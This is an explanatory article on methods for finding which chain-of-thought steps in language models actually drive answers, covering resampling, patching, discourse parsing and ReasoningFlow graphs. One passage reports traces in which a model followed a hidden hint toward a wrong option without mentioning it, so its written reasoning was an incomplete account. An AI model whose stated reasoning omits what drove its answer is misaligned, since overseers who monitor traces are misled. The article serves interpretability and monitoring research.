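# Finding the load-bearing steps in language model chains of thought

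## What it means for a reasoning step to drive an answer

A chain of thought is the text that a large language model writes before it gives its answer. When asked how long a binary number is, a model may first write several dozen sentences of arithmetic, revisions and checks. Developers train models to do this because it improves their answers, and safety researchers read the text for signs of what a model is about to do. Both groups have reason to care which sentences affect the answer, since many could be removed without changing it.

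A trace is the full text of a chain of thought, and a step is one unit of it, usually a sentence. A step is load-bearing if changing or removing it changes the distribution of the model's answers. This definition is incomplete unless it specifies how the step is changed, because different changes identify different steps as load-bearing.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The network takes in the user's question and everything the model has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Once the trace is finished, the model produces the answer in the same way.

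Each new token therefore depends on everything before it and nothing after it. If the model gets a multiplication wrong in the fourth sentence, the error is still part of its input when it writes the fortieth. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a scheme for labelling the structure of traces, compares them to improvised speech, in which dependencies run only from left to right, and contrasts this with organised prose, in which early sentences often depend on later ones. A model can't go back and rewrite its opening to suit its conclusion, as an essayist can, so it can only correct a mistake in the text that follows, for example by writing "Wait" and continuing from there.

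The random draw matters just as much. The network is deterministic, so the same text always yields the same probabilities, but two runs on the same question may draw different tokens at the third word, and from there on the network is working from different inputs. *ThoughtProbe* (2025), a method for searching among such alternatives, treats the result as a tree with the question at the root, a step at each node and an answer at the end of each branch. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put the same idea as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* is a sum over every trace S = (s₁, …, sₙ) that the model could write:

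P(a | q) = Σ_S P(a | s₁, …, sₙ, q) × Π_i P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, q)

The product on the right is the probability that the model writes that trace, step by step. The other factor is the probability of the answer given that trace.

A prompt defines a distribution of traces, and any one trace is a single sample from it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that one sample is not enough to support causal claims. To know whether a step mattered, we need to know what would have happened if it had been different, and a single trace doesn't show that.

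The full tree of possible continuations is too large to list, so researchers sample from it. They cut the trace at a chosen point, keep everything before the cut and let the model continue until it reaches an answer. Each continuation is called a rollout. If they sample a hundred rollouts from the same point, the share that end in each answer estimates the answer distribution at that point. To find out whether a step made a difference, they compare the distribution with the step to the distribution without it.

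The usual yardstick for the comparison is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

Suppose that rollouts split evenly between answers A and B without a given step, and that nine in ten end in A with it. Taking the first distribution as P and the second as Q, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the step changed nothing, both ratios would be 1 and the divergence would be 0. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping them here gives 0.37. The divergence also doesn't show which answer the step favors. A step that made nine in ten rollouts end in B would also score 0.51, so a high score can come from a step that leads the model away from a correct answer.

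### The bits in 66666

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) includes an example trace in which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model, is asked how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has when written in base 2. The sentences in the trace are numbered from 0.

The model starts with the rule of thumb that each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits. The number has five digits, so the model calculates 5 × 4 = 20 in sentence 8 and repeats that answer in sentence 11. In sentence 12, it suggests checking the answer by either converting the number or looking for a leading zero that might affect the count. Sentence 13 reads, "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal". The number of bits would follow from the decimal value.

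The model carries out that plan in the next twenty sentences. It expands the number in powers of 16, adds the terms and gets 419,430. It then uses the rule that a number N needs floor(log₂ N) + 1 bits, places 419,430 between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, and reaches 19 in sentence 41. Sentence 44 reads "There's a discrepancy here". The model redoes the conversion and gets 419,430 again. Sentence 65 is a question about why the two results differ, and sentence 66 gives the correct explanation: "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted." The digit 6 is 110 in binary and becomes 0110 only when padded to four places, so the first digit contributes three bits and the other four contribute sixteen. The model goes back and forth for a few more sentences before it settles on 19.

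Four sentences in the trace could each be said to have produced the 19, in different senses. Sentence 13 is a natural choice because the trace changes direction there. But 19 first appears as the answer in sentence 41, and the reason for it comes in sentence 66, although sentence 12 had already mentioned a leading zero.

### Four things "load-bearing" can mean

A researcher can test whether the answers depend on the meaning of sentence 13 by replacing it with a sentence that means something different and having the model rewrite everything after it. Bogdan and colleagues list several sentences that the model produced at that position on other draws. One was "Let me think about the conversion process." Another began "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", which is nearly the same as sentence 13, and a fair test has to exclude such near-copies. Counterfactual importance, the main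 resampling measure, relies on this kind of replacement.

*Would the answers change if the content were absent from the whole trace?* A model that does not propose the decimal conversion at sentence 13 may well propose it at sentence 20. Replacing sentence 13 would then make little difference to the answers, even if every successful rollout eventually used the conversion. Macar and colleagues therefore also compute a score from only those rollouts in which nothing similar to the step appears again. The two tests can disagree about the same sentence without either being wrong, because replacement measures the effect of writing an idea at one point, while absence measures the effect of having the idea anywhere in the trace.

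*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a step matters by making it wrong. It shifts the numbers in the step by small random amounts, leaves the wording alone and makes the model answer at once. In the 66666 trace, for example, one might change the 393,216 in sentence 23 by a few units. If the model's confidence in its original answer barely changes, the paper classes the step as "decorative" rather than "true" thinking. The test suits calculations, but it is much less clear how to apply it to sentence 13, a proposal whose only number is the one in the question. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may not have used the figure, or may have used it and compensated for the error.

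*Would the answers change if the internal activity at the step were swapped?* As the network processes a step, it computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, which it uses when processing later tokens. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes how to swap them. Researchers run the model on one text and save its activations, then run it on a second text while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones, and see how the output changes. If the first text is "The Louvre is in" and the second is "The Colosseum is in", they check whether the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris. Because the words of the second text stay the same, patching is the only one of the four tests that can separate what a step states from what the network computes while processing it. In principle, patching could show that an empty remark such as "Hmm, let's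 see" matters a great deal, even if the other tests show no effect.

### Necessary, sufficient, and written twice

Whichever change researchers make, they can test whether a step is necessary or sufficient for the right answer. A step is necessary if the model loses the right answer without it, and sufficient if it leads to the right answer even when other support is missing. Yu and colleagues adapt definitions by Judea Pearl, a founder of modern causal inference. Their probability of necessity is the chance that a correct answer would have been wrong if a corrupted version had replaced the step and the model had rewritten the rest. Their probability of sufficiency is the chance that a wrong answer would have been right if the reasoning had been added. They apply necessity to single steps and sufficiency to the whole trace, though other researchers test single steps for both.

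Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the problem of computing 99² + 99 + 1 in one's head. Suppose, to make a small example of it, that a trace runs as follows:

1. 99² + 99 is 99 × 100, which is 9,900.
2. Checking another way, 99² is 9,801, and 9,801 + 99 is 9,900.
3. Now add 1.

Lines 1 and 2 both contain 9,900, so if we delete either one, the model still gets the number from the other and answers 9,901. Judged by single deletions, neither line is necessary. But if we delete both, the model has to work the number out again or guess. The pair is therefore necessary, and each line is sufficient without the other.

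This works like an OR gate, a circuit that is on whenever at least one of its inputs is on, and Heimersheim and Nanda use it to explain the same problem inside networks. When two components back each other up, corrupting either one in a normal run changes nothing, while restoring either one in a corrupted run repairs the output. When two components need each other, as in an AND gate, corrupting either one damages the output, and restoring only one repairs nothing. Testing only by removal therefore misses components that have a backup, while testing only by restoring misses components that need another one to work.

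Traces contain many backups. In the 66666 trace, sentences 41, 43, 63, 69 and 70 all give the number of bits as 19. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) deleted steps one at a time from the traces of four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, and checked whether the rest still yielded the correct answer. For each model on each set, deleting a step lost the answer at most 8.9% of the time.

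Deleting one step leaves all the later steps in place, including those the model wrote only because the deleted step was there and any that state the answer outright. The experiment therefore does not show that nine-tenths of a trace is padding. A sentence like "So the answer is -21" is sufficient by itself, since the model can copy the number, but it doesn't show how the model got there. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) strip out such sentences before they search for the steps that matter. They also require the remaining steps to be text the model would plausibly write in response to the question.

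The other problem comes from the distinction between direct and total effects. A step's total effect includes everything it causes through later steps, while its direct effect is what remains when the later text is held fixed. Sentence 13 could easily have a large total effect and almost no direct one, because it starts the decimal conversion, but once the conversion is on the page the model can read off 419,430 without using sentence 13. Resampling the rest of the trace captures the total effect. Deleting a sentence and keeping the rest comes closer to measuring the direct effect, which is a large part of why deletion makes the steps in a trace seem to matter so little. Bogdan and colleagues draw the same distinction between resampling and their method of stopping later tokens from attending to a step, which is meant to measure direct effects.

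### Premise, main point, cause and report

A sentence can have four roles that readers don't usually distinguish. It can be a logical premise from which the answer follows, a rhetorically central point that neighbouring sentences support or elaborate, a cause of the answer in one of the senses above, or a faithful report of what produced the answer. These roles tend to coincide in a well-made human argument, so a reader who finds the main point has usually found the reason too. In a trace, a sentence can have one of these roles without the others.

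Macar and colleagues give an example from a model that screens job applicants. When the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" appears, the final answer is "no" 99% of the time. The sentence reads like the main point, but its causal effect is tiny because the text before it has already determined the answer. By contrast, the words "maybe I can calculate" in sentence 13 of the 66666 trace don't imply the number 19, so the sentence is not a premise, but the model might never do the arithmetic that leads to 19 without it. The second derivation of 9,900 above is a good premise, but deleting it changes nothing.

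Whether a step drives an answer is also separate from whether it accurately reports where the answer came from. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong option, and selected traces that ended in that option but never mentioned the hint. When they moved portions of these traces to a prompt without the hint, the model chose the wrong option more often. The written reasons were therefore causes of the answer, but they were an incomplete report of where it came from because they left out the hint. A step can also be a true report and have no effect on the answer. For example, a model that could answer correctly without any working might write "I already know this one".

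### Reading as a substitute for intervening

All the tests described so far are laborious. Bogdan and colleagues draw a hundred rollouts at each sentence, and their traces average 144 sentences, so mapping a single trace can take about 14,000 continuations. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required currently makes resampling better suited to offline analysis than to real-time monitoring. Patching requires access to the network's internals, which the makers of closed models do not give to outsiders. Discourse parsing, the automatic labelling of how each part of a text relates to the others, needs only the text. If a parse could locate the load-bearing steps, it could replace these tests with much less work.

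People may not be able to tell which steps matter by reading a trace. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people a step from a trace together with four earlier steps, and asked which of the four, if removed, would make the model write something different. They picked the right one 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. In one item the later step was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the more obvious earlier sentence that also gives the length of the sprints.

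Part of that result comes from the way the test works. The question also gave the length of the sprints, so the model did not depend on the obvious sentence for it. The test also measures changes in the next sentence, not in the final answer, which the models got right on every problem used. Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. When Nikankin and colleagues had a strong language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort steps into removable and important ones by reading alone, its accuracy did not exceed 60%. In a post explaining their work, Bogdan and Macar warn that an intuitive reading will often miss the sentences with the greatest effect.

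But the volunteers and Gemini judged importance directly, without a discourse parse. A parser labels relations between clauses, such as evidence or contrast, and importance would have to be inferred from the pattern of labels. The 66666 trace gives some reason to think this could work. Its reasoning changes direction at a sentence that begins with "Alternatively", and the conflict between 20 and 19 appears in one that begins "Wait, but earlier I thought". Parsers use words like these as cues. Whether such cues mark the steps that interventions pick out, in this trace and in others, depends first on what a parser extracts from a text.

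## Parsing a text for its rhetorical relations

Much of the work on discourse parsing goes back to Rhetorical Structure Theory, or RST. William Mann, Sandra Thompson and Christian Matthiessen began developing it around 1983 at the University of Southern California. They were working on programs that write text and could find no theory of text structure detailed enough to guide them. *Rhetorical Structure Theory* (Mann and Thompson, 1988) sets out the version that analysts still use.

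The analyst first cuts the text into elementary discourse units, which are usually clauses. Next, the analyst looks for neighbouring units that are related, such as when one supports the other or adds detail to it, and names the relation. In most relations, one unit (the nucleus) matters more to the writer's purpose than the other (the satellite). In a few, such as contrast, both units matter equally and both are nuclei. The analyst then treats the pair as a single span, which can be related to its own neighbour, and keeps joining spans until one tree covers the whole text. Only neighbours can join, and each span belongs to only one larger span, so no branches cross.

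In the sentence "Both numbers are odd, so their sum is even, so it can't be 27," the first clause is evidence for the second, and the two together are evidence for the third. "It can't be 27" is therefore the nucleus of the whole sentence.

RST defines each relation by what the writer wants to achieve. To label a satellite as evidence, the analyst must think that the reader might not believe the nucleus, will accept the satellite, and will find the nucleus easier to believe after understanding the satellite. The analyst must also think that the writer intended this effect. An RST parse is thus an interpretation of the writer's intentions. The RST site's *Intro to RST* states that the theory describes texts, not the processes of writing or understanding them.

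The table below gives eight relations likely to appear in reasoning, simplified from the RST site's *Relation Definitions*. The examples are invented, with the nucleus in italics.

| Relation | What the satellite does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Makes the nucleus easier to believe | *419,430 is even.* It ends in 0. |
| Cause | Presents what brought the nucleus about | *The count came out too high* because the first digit starts with a zero. |
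| Condition | Presents a situation on which the nucleus depends | If the first digit were 8, *the answer would be 20.* |
| Elaboration | Adds detail | *The number has five digits.* All of them are 6. |
| Antithesis | Presents an idea that the writer rejects in favour of the nucleus | The answer isn't 20. *It is 19.* |
| Restatement | Repeats the nucleus in other words | *The number needs 19 bits.* That is, it is 19 binary digits long. |
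| Evaluation | Gives the writer's opinion of the nucleus | *I could convert it to decimal.* That seems safer. |
| Solutionhood | Poses a question or problem that the nucleus answers | Why do the results differ? *Leading zeros don't count.* |

The cause relation links events in the subject matter, here the zero and the miscount it caused. In this context, it is easy to misread as a claim about what caused the writer to write either clause. The effect is the nucleus of a cause relation. If the writer cares more about the cause, RST has a separate relation, result, in which the cause is the nucleus and the effect is the satellite.

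### From a tree to a ranking

Linguists had long speculated that the nuclei of an RST tree would make a good summary of the text. In *The Rhetorical Parsing, Summarization, and Generation of Natural Language Texts*, Marcu (1997) turned this idea into a score, and that score makes parsing a candidate method for finding important steps.

Every node of the tree gets a promotion set, which contains the most important units in the span below it. For a single unit, the set is the unit itself. For a larger span, it is the promotion set of the nucleus, or of all the nuclei if there are several. A unit therefore rises through the tree for as long as it sits on the nucleus side, and stops at the first relation that makes it part of a satellite. Its score depends on how high it gets. For a unit *u* in a tree *D* with *d* levels, leaving aside a special case for parentheses:

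score(u, D, d) = d, if u is in the promotion set of D's top node

score(u, D, d) = max[score(u, left branch, d − 1), score(u, right branch, d − 1)], otherwise

Marcu applies this method to a short magazine passage about the weather on Mars. The passage's tree has six levels. The clause "Mars experiences frigid weather conditions" reaches the top and scores 6. The phrase "because of the low atmospheric pressure", which explains why liquid water on Mars evaporates, gets the lowest score, 1. This result is sensible for a summary, which can leave out that explanation.

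The same rule can be applied by hand to seven sentences from the 66666 trace. This is only an illustration, since it treats the seven as a complete text, uses sentences rather than clauses as units, and relies on one plausible reading of the relations. It also needs two relations that are not in the table above: preparation, in which the satellite gets the reader ready for the nucleus, and background, in which the satellite helps the reader understand the nucleus.

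At the bottom of the tree, sentence 11 restates sentence 8, sentence 13 prepares for sentence 41, and sentence 66 answers the question in sentence 65. One level up, sentences 8, 11, 13 and 41 form an antithesis between the values 20 and 19. The writer eventually favours 19, so sentence 41 moves up the tree. Sentence 44 is background for the explanation in sentence 66, which also moves up. At the top, that explanation is evidence for 19, so sentence 41 is the nucleus of the whole text.

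| Sentence | Content | Where it stops | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | The number has 19 bits | Top of the tree | 4 |
| 66 | Leading zeros are not counted | Second level, as evidence for 41 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 × 4 = 20 bits | Third level, as the rejected idea | 2 |
| 44 | There is a discrepancy | Third level, as background | 2 |
| 11 | Repeats the 20 | Bottom, as a restatement | 1 |
| 13 | Proposes converting to decimal | Bottom, as preparation | 1 |
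| 65 | Asks why the results differ | Bottom, as a question | 1 |

Sentence 13, where the trace changes direction, ties for last place with a repetition and a question. An analyst who took the explanation to be the point of the passage could make the second half the nucleus, which would swap sentences 66 and 41 but leave sentence 13 at the bottom. To raise it, the analyst would have to treat the plan as the nucleus and the calculation as an elaboration of it. RST allows this, since a satellite can elaborate a process by giving one of its steps. But Marcu also requires that a relation between two large spans hold between their most important units. The antithesis between 20 and 19 would not hold between 20 and a suggestion to use decimals, so the relations higher up would have to change as well. In this passage the rules rank sentences that state results above sentences that start a process,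 but this ranking does not establish whether the higher-ranked sentences cause the answer.

Marcu also wrote a program to build the trees and described it in *The Rhetorical Parsing of Natural Language Texts*. The program looks for cue phrases such as "although" and "because", uses them to split the text and propose relations, and then works out every tree that those relations allow. It usually finds several and keeps the one that leans furthest to the right, on the theory that people put their main idea first and then elaborate on it.

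To test the ranking, Marcu had 13 judges rate each part of five *Scientific American* texts by how much it belonged in a summary. The program picked 66% of the sentences the judges considered important, and 68% of its picks were sentences they considered important. Random selection scored 38.4% on both measures, and the summarizer in Microsoft Office 97 scored 41% and 39%. Marcu also compared importance scores from the program's trees with those from trees two trained analysts drew by hand. The analysts' scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with each other, but the program's scores had correlations of only 0.48 and 0.45 with theirs.

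This is decent evidence that nuclei match what readers find important in edited prose. It doesn't show whether nuclei affect the text that follows them, because the judges were choosing material for a summary, and no one changed a sentence to see what happened to the text after it.

### Alternatives to the single tree

An RST tree allows only one relation between two spans, which is sometimes too few. *eRST* (Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) discusses a news report in which one clause contains both "but", which signals a concession, and "then", which signals a sequence in time.

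The Penn Discourse Treebank, or PDTB, avoids the problem by not building a tree. Annotators look for connectives such as "because", or for places where one could be inserted, and mark the two stretches of text that each connective relates. They don't join these pairs into a larger structure. Segmented Discourse Representation Theory, or SDRT, covers the whole text but builds a graph, in which a unit can have several relations at once. In "John bought an apartment. But he rented it", the second sentence both continues the story and contrasts with the first. But SDRT does not mark one side of a relation as more central. Marcu's ranking needs both a hierarchy and nuclei, so it can't be applied directly to PDTB or SDRT annotations.

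Enhanced RST (eRST), proposed by Zeldes and colleagues, keeps the RST tree and its nuclei but adds relations that may cross the branches or run alongside an existing relation. It also records the words that signal each relation. An eRST analysis of a trace could link a late correction directly to the early mistake, and the tree could still be used for ranking.

### How accurate parsing is now

*The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025) reports on a discourse parsing competition that covered 39 datasets, 16 languages and six frameworks. The organizers scored the first two tasks, splitting text into units and finding connectives, by F1, which combines the share of true items that a system finds with the share of its findings that are right. The best average for splitting text was 91.6 out of 100 when sentence boundaries came with the data and 87.4 when they did not.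 Finding connectives was harder, with a best average of 81.5. The third task was to name the relation between two spans, choosing from 17 labels. The winner, DeDisCo, was right 71.2% of the time. It is a language model with just under four billion parameters that a team at Georgetown University trained for the task.

That figure is higher than we should expect from a working parser, because the organizers told the systems which two spans to relate. A parser starting from raw text has to find the pairs itself, and to build an RST tree it also has to pick the nucleus. Systems also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. DeDisCo scored 76.5% on GUM, a large English corpus annotated in eRST, and 68.3% on GENTLE, a collection in the same format that has no training data of its own. None of the 39 datasets consists of reasoning traces, so those would be unfamiliar to a parser too.

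General-purpose language models do worse when they get instructions but no training on the task. Li and Carenini (2025), in *BeDiscovER*, tested ten of them, including DeepSeek-R1, several sizes of Qwen3, and GPT-5-mini, on a sample of the same relation data. GPT-5-mini with high reasoning effort was the best overall, and it was still far behind DeDisCo:

| Framework | GPT-5-mini | DeDisCo |
|---|---|---|
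| RST | 46.6% | 64.9% |
| eRST | 36.0% | 71.8% |
| PDTB | 47.4% | 79.0% |
| SDRT | 37.9% | 83.0% |

Li and Carenini also had the models build whole SDRT graphs for dialogues. On chats between players of an online game, DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 66.3 for deciding which utterances to connect, but only 38.7 when it also had to label the relation correctly. A version of Llama 3 trained for the task reached 77.5 and 60.7. Naming the relation seems to be the main difficulty. The models also had trouble putting events in order when a news story mentioned them far apart. Longer reasoning did not reliably help on many of the tasks. Models larger or newer than GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, may well do better.

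For ranking steps, the position of a parser's errors matters as much as the error rate. Confusing elaboration with evidence doesn't change Marcu's scores as long as the parser picks the right nucleus. But if it picks the wrong nucleus near the top of the tree, another unit is ranked above the most important one in the text.

### Discourse structure as a hint

One line of research does connect discourse structure to correct answers. In *DIMSUM*, Sharma, Barman and colleagues (2025) selected the harder problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, keeping only those with at least four premises. They annotated ten problems by hand with SDRT relations and had Llama 3.1 70B use these as examples to annotate the rest. They then gave several Llama models each problem with and without its annotation.

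Accuracy rose for every model. Llama 2 13B went from 18.4% to 48.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 79.2% to 88.2%. Llama 3.1 70B had little room to improve on the original problems, going from 96.0% to 98.3%. But when Sharma and colleagues moved the problems to an unfamiliar setting, for example by replacing food with digital files, its accuracy was 59.6% without the annotation and 89.9% with it.

One of their examples shows how this can help. Someone picks kiwis on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, and the problem mentions that some of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. A careless solver subtracts the small ones. The annotation labels that remark as background, which the instructions define as context that the computation does not require, so the model should leave it out.

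These gains are large, but they don't show which reasoning steps cause an answer. Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of adding useful annotations to the problem. They did not annotate, change or remove any step of the reasoning that the model wrote in response. For the smaller models, the annotations came from a much stronger model and may have contained part of the solution, since the annotation rules also cover intermediate steps of the computation. Help from a stronger model can't be the whole explanation, because the 70B model benefited from its own annotations. But they compared the annotated problems only with plain ones. A better test of discourse structure would also give the models notes of similar length that the same 70B model wrote without the relations.

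### Where traces fit badly

Mann, Matthiessen and Thompson (1989) based Rhetorical Structure Theory on more than 400 texts, including memos, recipes, advertisements and magazine articles. They assume that a text is coherent because all its parts serve a single purpose of the writer. This assumption is hard to maintain for a trace that backtracks. When the model wrote that 66666 has 20 bits, that was its answer, and the model rejected it only after the decimal calculation gave a different result. A parser that stopped at sentence 11 would make sentence 8 the nucleus of sentences 8 and 11, while one that read to the end would put sentence 8 in a satellite. The later parse fairly describes the finished text, but the model didn't have that text when it wrote the sentences in between.

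Verification has no relation of its own in RST. If a second calculation agrees with the first, an analyst would probably call it evidence or a restatement, and either label makes it a satellite. If it disagrees, the analyst would probably call the pair an antithesis, and the second result might become the nucleus. The label would then depend on the check's result, even though the decision to check was the same in both cases. The definition of evidence also fits poorly, because it requires a writer who wants to convince a reader, and a model's recalculation of 419,430 may not have that purpose.

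Distance is also a problem. Sentence 66 explains what was wrong with the multiplication in sentence 8, but an RST tree can connect the two only through the large spans that contain them. The tree also gives each sentence only one position, even if a dozen later sentences use its result. SDRT and eRST allow the extra links, but a parser would still have to find them. A trace of 144 sentences, the average length in the study by Bogdan and colleagues, contains 10,296 pairs of sentences that could be related.

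The remaining difficulty is that traces are unedited. Marcu's program is biased toward right-leaning trees because writers tend to put the main idea first, but a trace usually ends with its answer. The program also relies on writers using cue phrases consistently, and a model can write "Wait" and then confirm what it already had. If an editor deleted the 20, opened with the 19 and explained the leading zero in the next sentence, RST would handle the result easily. ReasoningFlow takes the unedited text and replaces the tree with a graph whose labels are made for traces.

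## Discourse graphs designed for reasoning traces

Jinu Lee and colleagues at the University of Illinois designed *ReasoningFlow* for text that backtracks, repeats itself and checks its own results. Each step of a trace becomes a node in a network, and labelled arrows, called edges, run from earlier nodes to later ones that build on or respond to them. The network therefore has no loops, but a node can have many edges in and out, and edges can cross. RST trees don't allow crossings, and Lee and colleagues found that they would have to remove about 42.6% of the edges in their data to avoid them.

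### Building a graph

The first step is to split the trace into nodes. Most nodes are whole sentences, but a sentence becomes two nodes if its clauses serve different purposes. In "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check," the first clause gives a result and the second is a plan to check it. A sentence that makes a claim and then gives the reason for it stays a single node. In the automatic version, a simple rule finds the paragraphs and a language model splits them further.

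A language model then gives each node one of eight labels. A planning node describes what to do next, such as a strategy for the whole problem or just "Numerator:". A reasoning node derives something new from earlier nodes by calculation, logic or guesswork. A reflection is an opinion about earlier nodes, such as "This seems off", and removing it should leave no gap in the logic. A conclusion proposes an answer, which the reasoning model may later drop, so a trace can have several. The other four labels are for recalled facts, restatements, assumptions and examples. The user's question has a separate label, context.

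The last stage finds the edges by prompting a model, one node at a time, to identify which earlier nodes that node depends on and how. The answer should be a minimal complete set, with enough earlier nodes to judge whether the step is right and none that could be left out. Asking about one node at a time takes far fewer calls than asking about every pair, and it avoids the very long output that a single request for all the edges would produce. A graph of 144 nodes takes 144 calls for its edges and a few more for the rest, whereas resampling a trace of that length takes about 14,000 continuations.

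Five of the 14 edge labels matter most for finding load-bearing steps:

| Edge | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Infer | A premise | Something that follows from it |
| Execute | A plan | The step that carries it out |
| Verify | A claim, or a doubt about one | A plan to check it |
| Backtrack | A plan | An alternative plan |
| Attack | A claim | A later step that contradicts or corrects it |

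The remaining labels include ones for restatements, examples, the division of a plan into parts, and agreement between two independent results (called "support"). Three of them record whether a reflection approves of an earlier node, rejects it or expresses uncertainty about it.

These labels solve one of the problems with RST. The verify edge marks the decision to check, and a support or attack edge marks the result, so the label for the decision no longer depends on how the check came out. However, the scheme records less detail about inference, because its single infer label covers several relations that RST analysts distinguish, including cause, background and condition.

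### Part of the 66666 trace as a graph

The drawing below illustrates the published definitions, applied by hand to nine sentences of the 66666 trace. It omits the sentences between them.

```
8 -infer-> 11 -verify-> 12 -backtrack-> 13 -execute-> 19 -infer-> 32 -infer-> 41

11 -attack-> 41          8 -attack-> 66
11 -uncertain-> 44      41 -infer-> 66
41 -uncertain-> 44
```

The top line starts at the first answer, 20 bits, in sentences 8 and 11. It then goes through the planned check in 12 and the decimal conversion in 13, 19 and 32, and ends at the answer of 19 bits in 41. The other edges mark 41 as contradicting 11, 44 as a comment on the discrepancy, and 66 as a correction of 8. Unlike an RST tree, the graph links 66 directly to 8.

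Another annotator might draw sentence 13 as a more specific version of the plan in sentence 12 instead of an alternative to it, since sentence 12 already mentions converting the number.

### How reliable the graphs are

To test the scheme, four members of the team annotated 31 traces by hand, with two people working separately on each. The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, answering questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.885 for node labels and 0.919 for edges, and researchers usually consider values above 0.8 reliable. But the annotators belonged to the team that designed the labels. They also started from the same segmentation, so the figures don't measure disagreement about where to split the traces.

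Lee and colleagues then had Gemini models annotate 1,260 traces containing about 248,000 nodes. They chose the models by testing several on the traces they had labelled by hand. Gemini 3 Flash was the best at labelling nodes, with an F1 of 0.865. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at finding and labelling edges, but its F1 was only 0.646. Its alpha with the human annotators was 0.677 for edges, compared with 0.919 between humans. Requests to Pro failed repeatedly for 289 of the traces, so Flash labelled the edges in those traces instead, a task on which its F1 was 0.583.

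A later check compared the automatic annotations of 30 traces before and after one person corrected them, and gave much higher figures, 0.909 for nodes and 0.869 for edges. This test is easier to pass because a sentence often has more than one defensible set of premises, and someone who would have drawn a different edge from scratch may leave a reasonable one alone. Missing edges are also easy to overlook, because finding them means searching through the earlier nodes. Lee and colleagues call these results judgments of acceptability and expect that annotating from scratch would lower them. The 0.869 therefore indicates how much of a graph a reader would accept, whereas how closely it matches a graph people would draw independently is better judged by the earlier 0.646.

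The difference matters for anyone who follows a path through the graph, because errors accumulate along it. If each edge were independently right with probability 0.646, a path of five edges would be entirely right 11% of the time, compared with 50% at 0.869. This is a rough estimate. F1 is not quite a probability, and an edge with the wrong label still connects two nodes, so the true loss may be smaller. But one missing edge can cut off everything before it. In the drawing, losing the edge from 13 to 19 would separate the decimal calculation from the sentence where it was proposed. A false edge wrongly brings in every node that leads to it.

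Some evidence suggests that missing edges are not a serious problem in practice. Lee and colleagues inspected 30 faulty steps that had no path to an answer in the automatic graphs, and found that an overlooked edge was the cause in only 10% of them.

### Simpler labels and other structures

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort sentences into eight categories by their function in the solution. The most common were active computation (32.7% of sentences), fact retrieval (20.1%), plan generation (15.5%) and uncertainty management (14.0%), which includes backtracking. The others were problem setup, result consolidation, self checking and final answer emission.

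The same prompt asked GPT-4o to list the earlier sentences that each sentence "depends on", which gives a graph with unlabelled edges. It also told the model to make sure that a path led from the earlier sentences to the final answer. That instruction encourages the model to connect steps whether or not they contributed, so the lists are a poor guide to which steps went unused. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) includes a more cautious prompt, which asks only for direct dependencies and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. Researchers could use these scores to give less weight to a long path of doubtful edges.

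Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, use larger units and build a tree. Their tool, LCoT2Tree, first has the language model DeepSeek-V3 summarise the trace as a numbered list of main steps. It then splits the trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to the summary steps it works on and labels it as a continuation of the previous thought, an exploration, a backtrack or a verification. If a thought moves on to a later step, it goes below the previous thought in the tree. If it returns to step 2, for example, it starts a new branch below the most recent thought at step 1. The tree records when a trace goes back to an earlier stage, but not which earlier results a thought uses.

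*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, CoT2Graph. For every pair of steps, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies the earlier step's relation to the later one as inference, background, observation, reflection on the reasoning, repetition or none. It also rates the strength of the link from 0 to 10. Steps that repeat each other merge into one node, so the graph can contain loops. On a sample of 95 pairs, the model agreed with the majority of three annotators (two people and a Claude model) 85.3% of the time. The team chose the pairs to represent the different labels, so this figure doesn't measure what share of the edges in a whole trace the model would find.

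### Whether models share a structure

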